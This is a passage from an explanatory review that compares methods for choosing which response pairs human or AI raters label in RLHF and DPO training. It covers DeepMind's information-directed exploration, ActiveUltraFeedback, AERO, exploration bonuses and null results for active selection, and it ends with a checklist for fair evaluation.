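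The reward model also lets the policy learn from responses that nobody has labelled. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the updates include the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. After each labelled batch, the algorithm repeats this with 64 new prompts and no labels. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, it did better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online algorithm.

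### Choosing the pair with the most disagreement

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs to show the rater. Online RLHF picks a pair at random, while information-directed exploration picks the pair on which 100 reward heads disagree most. A head is a small network that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a reward. Each head adds the outputs of two networks, one that training adjusts and one that keeps its random starting weights. The fixed networks make the heads' predictions differ until training on labels brings them closer. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

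For every pair, each head predicts the chance that the first response wins. The algorithm picks the pair whose predictions have the largest variance, a simpler measure than the expected information gain.

In one prompt, the task was to classify a remark about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two would teach the learner almost nothing about sentiment.

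The heads in this example had not yet learned from any labels, so their disagreement could reflect only how differently the model represented the responses. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding near-duplicates. Showing the two least similar responses would be an easy way to test this.

### Separating online updates from pair choice

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. But the two algorithms differ in several ways:

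| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the compared responses | starting model | policy from the last round | latest policy | latest policy |
| Pair shown to the rater | random | random | random | highest variance |
| Pairs used to update the policy | random | random | include highest and lowest predicted reward | include highest and lowest predicted reward |
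| Uses ε | no | no | yes | yes |

Moving from offline to online RLHF introduces fresher responses, better use of the reward model and the ε term all at once. Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration isolates the effect of pair choice much better. The reward head also differs slightly between those two, but Asghari and colleagues found that this change didn't help the other algorithms.

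The paper concludes that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each offer "enormous gains". However, it shows the gain from exploration only as the distance between two curves, and doesn't report how many labels the choice of pairs saves on its own. The 10-fold figure compares the full method with the weakest of the four algorithms, so a developer who already collects labels in rounds would save less by switching to it.

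The saving in labels doesn't seem to require much more text generation. The online algorithms generate 32 responses per label, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline RLHF generates about four per label, two for the rater and two for training the policy, or about 800,000 for 200,000 labels. At an equal number of labels, though, the online algorithms generate eight times as much text.

Asghari and colleagues report no correction for length and no results from repeated runs, and they say they didn't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

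### The projected 1,000-fold gain

The study also projects that a million labels with information-directed exploration would match a billion labels with offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b take different values for each algorithm. The exponent b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

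The reported gains imply the ratio between the two exponents. When the new algorithm goes from 20,000 labels to a million, a 50-fold increase, offline RLHF would have to go from 200,000 to a billion to match it, a 5,000-fold increase. Since ln 5,000 / ln 50 is about 2.2, the new algorithm's exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold rather than 1,000-fold.

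The offline curve would also have to keep its shape out to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had prompts. If offline RLHF levels off before then, no number of labels would let it match the new algorithm, and the ratio would be meaningless.

### Pairs with a large difference in quality

The DeepMind algorithm chooses among responses from a single policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose from a much more varied pool, with 30 open models from 12 families each answering every prompt. An AI judge scored the two selected responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. The researchers then used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

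The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The middle column shows the average across four benchmarks that test maths, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The researchers estimate that differences below 0.8 points in that column and 2 points in the last one could be noise.

| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
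| Most uncertain winner | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30, by the judge's scores | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large and small Qwen model, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For fine-tuning, the rules from the dueling bandit literature did worse than choosing pairs at random. Double Thompson sampling tends to pair two strong responses, which keeps regret low but leaves little difference for DPO to learn from. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs a response that looks best under one random draw of the rewards with one that looks worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of one response's chance of beating the other. With either of the last two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 labels on random pairs.

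This is compatible with the theory of information gain, which values a comparison by how much it teaches the learner about the reward function. A comparison with a predictable winner teaches little, but DPO can still use it to move the policy from bad responses towards good ones, and the judge is unlikely to mislabel it.

The last row of the table supports this explanation. That method assumes that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a better response than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It used no labels and gave the best fine-tuned model, so much of the benefit of large gaps doesn't depend on learning anyone's preferences. The same data gave by far the worst reward model, and the method lost much of its advantage when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training algorithms. Random pairs also did well with those algorithms, provided there were many pairs.

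More than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's advantage over random choice came from the chat benchmark, which relies on an AI judge. Generating 30 responses per prompt also takes a lot of computation, as Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge.

### Asking about only some of the prompts

A learner can also save labels by predicting some answers itself. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble of 20 reward heads to decide which prompts need a rater. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each head votes for the response it scores highest. The entropy of the votes is 0 if all the heads agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses. In each batch, an automatic threshold divides the prompts by entropy. The rater labels a pair of responses for each high-entropy prompt, and the ensemble labels a pair for each of the others.

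The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the number of labels from the rater in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that also chooses pairs with an ensemble and predicts some of the labels.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
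| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO reached the same win rate as SEA on the 8-billion-parameter model with about a third fewer labels, though this result comes from a single run. The AERO and SEA results for the smaller models are averages of three runs.

A control experiment on the Llama model with 1 billion parameters shows that the choice of prompts matters. Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the rater as AERO does but picked them at random, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. AERO had a higher average win rate than this random version at every number of labels. This is stronger evidence for careful selection than a comparison with online DPO, because online DPO also lacks AERO's predicted labels and 20 candidate responses.

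In a check of 6,381 predicted labels, 76.4% agreed with the rater. AERO uses predicted labels to train only the policy, so the ensemble doesn't learn from its own mistakes.

AERO also needs more computing than online DPO. Over three runs with the smallest model, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 labels, while online DPO used 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels. AERO used about three extra seconds of GPU time for each label it saved. That is worthwhile if a person needs minutes to compare two responses, but it may not be if an AI judge supplies the label. The amount of computing also rises with the size of the model.

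On another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, the differences disappeared. After a correction for length and formatting, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.2% with AERO, 17.7% with online DPO and 17.0% before preference training, and the margins of error overlapped.

### Exploration bonuses in practice

The experiments with exploration bonuses show smaller gains. Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO, whose theorem avoids exponential dependence on the reward range, with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no bonus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. On held-out prompts, the win rate was 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO.

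The win rates from each round give a rough idea of the labels saved. SE-POPO was at 68.2% after the second round and 73.3% after the third. If its win rate rose steadily in between, it reached iterative DPO's final 72.4% about four-fifths of the way through the third round, saving about 6% of the labels. The choice of comparison sampler may matter more than the bonus, since it made a difference of 1.8 points in the sampler test with plain DPO.

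The result on AlpacaEval 2.0 was better, with a length-corrected win rate of 40.1% for SE-POPO and 36.1% for iterative DPO. The correction matters because SE-POPO's responses were about 4% longer. Chen and colleagues give this benchmark little weight because its judge differs from the rater used in training, whereas in real use the same people would label the training data and judge the results. But their rater was a reward model, and a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, so a different judge helps to show whether the responses actually improved.

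Zhang and colleagues, who developed DEPO, report the same comparison with standard deviations. The win rate was 73.2% ± 0.5 with SE-POPO's bonus and 72.5% ± 0.7 with DPO, a gap of about one standard deviation. DEPO reached 74.1% ± 0.5. These results may not be independent of those from Chen and colleagues, because the average rewards of DPO, XPO and SE-POPO in the first two rounds match to the second decimal place, even though the reported standard deviations are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. The two papers' sampler tests may not be independent either.

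The DEPO paper also includes a programming experiment in which test cases replaced the preference model. In training, the program that passed more test cases was labeled as preferred, and the final score was the share of new problems solved. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for DPO. XPO and SE-POPO's bonus each improved on DPO by less than one percentage point at every level. These results are better evidence than a preference model's ratings because long or flattering answers can't raise the scores, but the paper gives no margins of error for them.

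### When random pairs do as well

Some experiments found no benefit from careful selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active preference learning (APL) with online DPO on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. APL first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The raters ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5.

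APL did not consistently achieve higher win rates than random choice, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already write responses varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

This result is weaker evidence against other rules, because APL doesn't measure disagreement between plausible reward functions. High entropy may only mean that a prompt can be answered in many wordings, and a large implicit gap means the model is already confident about the winner. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, large gaps helped when the pool contained both very weak and very strong models, but 16 responses from one policy rarely differ that much.

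APL did help in one setting, when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one rater and 12.4 with another (standard deviations were about 15 points). Accuracy hardly changed with APL.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also found that APL's performance depends on the model. APL did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. ActiveDPO's own rule measures how differently two responses would change the model's weights. It computes the gradient of each response's implicit reward, compresses the difference between the two gradients to 8,192 numbers and picks pairs unlike those already labelled. DEPO's bonus uses the same kind of formula, but with the model's internal activations instead of gradients.

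In each round, ActiveDPO chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs to label. In tests with three models on summaries and long answers, models trained on these pairs generally earned higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs. But the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, and each evaluation used only 100 prompts. Lin and colleagues add that selection methods tend to perform alike on very noisy data and on larger models, both of which a developer is likely to face.

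They also found that the best training data depends on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different examples, then trained both on each of three sets of preferences. One set gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. Labels chosen for one model may therefore be less useful for the next, which reduces the saving if a developer plans to reuse them.

A third null result comes from *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, which proposes a new method. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave each method the same number of labels and ran it three times. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B reached 59.0% with online DPO and 59.1% with both XPO and APL, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points. Results for two other models were just as close.

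The new method, MPG-DPO, reached 60.7%. A separate AI model scores responses on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and MPG-DPO uses past choices to estimate how the user trades one quality against another. It discards responses that lose under every plausible trade-off, then asks about a pair whose ranking depends on which of those trade-offs is right. Removing either step brought the result back to about 59%. MPG-DPO also started with some extra comparisons from the rater, so it had slightly more information than the other methods despite the equal budgets.

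### From simulated raters to people

None of these experiments collected new human labels. Simulated raters let researchers run many algorithms on hundreds of thousands of queries, but they omit several factors that could reduce the number of labels careful querying saves.

AERO's rater always gives the same answer to the same pair, whereas people often change their minds. AERO discards a pair when the heads are, on average, too unsure of the winner. This happens roughly when the predicted chance that a given option wins is between 29% and 71%. Noisier human answers would move more predictions into that range, so the same setting might discard many useful pairs. DeepMind's rater makes random errors, but they follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so its preferences never form cycles.

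People also take longer to judge some pairs than others. If a rule needs 30% fewer labels but selects pairs that take 40% longer to judge, the total judging time is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 of what it was, a saving of only 2%.

The robotics experiments of Bıyık, Christiano and their colleagues don't settle the matter, because neither group compared selected with random queries on human labels.

### A checklist for a fair test

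1. Give every method the same number of labels, including any used to start it off, and report computing and rating time as well. A plot of the whole learning curve is more useful than one ratio, and any extrapolated part should be marked.
2. Include a baseline that draws random pairs from the same pool of responses and trains the policy in the same way. AERO's random-prompt control follows this principle. A comparison with offline training doesn't show what pair choice adds.
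3. Use a judge that played no part in training, and check that other abilities survive. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, some models trained with a weak rater won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.
4. Control for length, since exploration bonuses can make responses longer and many judges prefer long answers.
5. Run several seeds and use enough test prompts. A few collapsed runs can change an average completely. With independent verdicts, separating win rates of 73.3% and 72.4% by two standard errors takes about 17,000 prompts per model, though judging both models on the same prompts reduces this.
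6. Collect new human labels for both the selected and the random pairs, without telling raters which is which, and repeat some pairs to measure consistency. A small test of a 10-fold saving, with 1,000 selected pairs against 10,000 random ones, would take about 370 hours at two minutes per comparison.
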